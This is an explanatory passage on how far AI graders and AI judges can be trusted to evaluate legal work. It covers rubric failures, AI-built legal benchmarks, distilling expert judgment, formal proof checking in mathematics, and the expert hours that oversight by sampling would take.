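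A good rubric doesn't make an AI grader fully reliable. In a Polish study, an AI grader with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. In a Thai study, examiners disagreed about answers that the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 AI graders, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's view, which was also defensible. AI graders may therefore fail to recognise a sound but unusual legal argument.

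On narrower questions, AI graders match lawyers better. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three AI models checked 45 answers against 341 yes-or-no criteria. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the attorneys scored 0.64 and the AI models between 0.71 and 0.73. Nagl cautions that these scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers compared the AI models with the attorneys' majority view and the attorneys with one another. A majority view is more consistent than any one person's. The model the researchers chose as grader still disagreed with the majority on about one criterion in eight.

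*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing without experts. One AI works out an answer from public legal documents, quoting its evidence. A second AI works out an answer from the same evidence without seeing the first one's conclusions. A third compares the two and looks for the cause of any difference. An AI writes the question and a list of what a correct answer must contain only after this comparison.

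The system produced 372 legal tasks this way. A person with a legal background reviewed 50 and found a serious problem in one. That is impressive for so little expert time, though with a sample of 50 the true rate of serious problems could be as high as about 11 percent. On 60 answers that people also graded, the AI judge's grades matched theirs on 96.7 percent of the individual items. The system can only produce questions that its sources settle, so it leaves out much of what clients pay senior lawyers for, such as advice on whether to accept a settlement.

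### Storing an expert's judgment

A profession that expects to lose experts could try to record their judgment while it still has them. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues describe how their company, Forum AI, does this in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). Its staff show senior experts AI answers and ask them to explain what is good or bad about each. The staff turn the explanations into written standards, which other experts use to label examples. Engineers then adjust an AI judge until it matches those labels about as closely as the experts agree with each other.

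So far the company has reported results for news coverage, not law. Its AI judge assessed whether answers were neutral and scored 0.86 out of 1 against the experts' agreed labels, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The experts took part at every stage except the last and spent several hundred hours in interviews across various fields.

The AI judge needs experts' labels because AI systems make many of the same mistakes, so its agreement with another AI would prove little. It also needs to be compared with experts again when the underlying model changes. Nagl cites research in which updates shifted the severity of AI judges' marking by up to 133 points in 1,000.

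In law, the standard itself also goes out of date. For example, Nagl reports that an amending law has postponed the European Union's human oversight duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for a group of systems that includes AI exam graders. A rubric written before the change would give credit for the old date and mark the new one wrong. An AI judge using that rubric would still agree perfectly with the experts' stored labels, so its accuracy report would not reveal the error.

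Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65 percent of their test questions fixed and replace the others as a field develops. Fixed questions are useful for comparing AI systems over time, but a court can suddenly change the right answer to any of them. A citator would show that a court had overturned a case, but someone would still have to work out which criteria depended on it and what the new answers should be. That person couldn't rely only on the stored judgment of an expert who retired before the ruling.

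### Why mathematics is easier to supervise

Mathematicians can avoid much of this work. A proof checker such as Lean checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People can rely on an AI's proof that passes, even if none of them could have found or followed it.

Experts still have to check that the proof establishes the intended claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the formal theorem may not match it. If a definition contains a mistake that means no object can satisfy it, every statement about all such objects is automatically true, and Lean will accept a proof of any of them. Checking the definitions takes mathematical knowledge, but usually much less work than checking the proof.

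Zhang and colleagues also work out when a person can verify a claim through small checks without following the whole argument. Each check needs a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI replies. For example, there is a test for whether a computer has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, and it catches any wrong result at least half the time. A wrong result has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten such tests.

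Legal arguments rarely allow a calculation like that. Nobody knows what share of bad arguments a partner would expose by looking up one citation, and the share would differ from one argument to the next. In the researchers' model, a person's reliability on each check also depends on expertise, effort and how demanding the check is, so expertise matters even when the checks are small. (They tried out their approach only with AI models in both roles, so those reliability figures are still unknown.)

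Some parts of legal work can be checked mechanically. In Chen and colleagues' system, ordinary code checks that every quotation appears in its source and redoes every sum. But as Nagl points out, finding a passage doesn't show that it means what the grader thinks it means. For example, a student may state a rule only to reject it. Some questions, such as whether a delay was "reasonable", may also have no settled answer until a judge decides the case.

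### Could non-experts do the supervising?

One view is that good tools will let people with little legal training supervise AI, so it matters less if fewer juniors become experts. The best evidence is that some of these systems need little expert time. One reviewer found a single serious problem in 50 legal tasks that AI had built, and lawyers who spend three hours on a rubric can use it to grade thousands of answers. AI models that critique other AI's work are also likely to improve.

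The opposing view is that we only know such tools work where experts or a mechanical test can score them. This describes the research accurately. Computers scored the programming problems, Litvak knew where the planted errors were, and experts verified the answers in the legal experiments. The tools may also work where no such check exists, but a firm that relied on them there would have no way to find out. In the one set of experiments that gave non-experts legal questions, extra AI help didn't make them more accurate overall.

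In a direct test, experienced lawyers and beginners would review AI-written memos with planted errors, including omissions, and half of each group would have an AI critic. If beginners with the critic caught as many errors as experienced lawyers with it, the first view would be right for that kind of work. If the critic helped experienced lawyers more, expertise would become more valuable as the tools improved. None of these studies made this comparison.

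Even if the second view is right, sampling could keep expert hours low, as it does in document review. Suppose an AI grader is wrong on about 10 percent of items. To measure that rate to within 3 points, an expert would need to check about 385 items, which takes 19 hours at three minutes each. If three experts in each of 50 areas of law each did this twice a year, the total would be about 5,800 hours a year, or the full-time work of three lawyers.

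But no three lawyers know 50 areas of law. The profession would need 150 specialists, each grading for less than 40 hours a year. That isn't enough time to develop or maintain expertise, so they would have to get it from other legal work.
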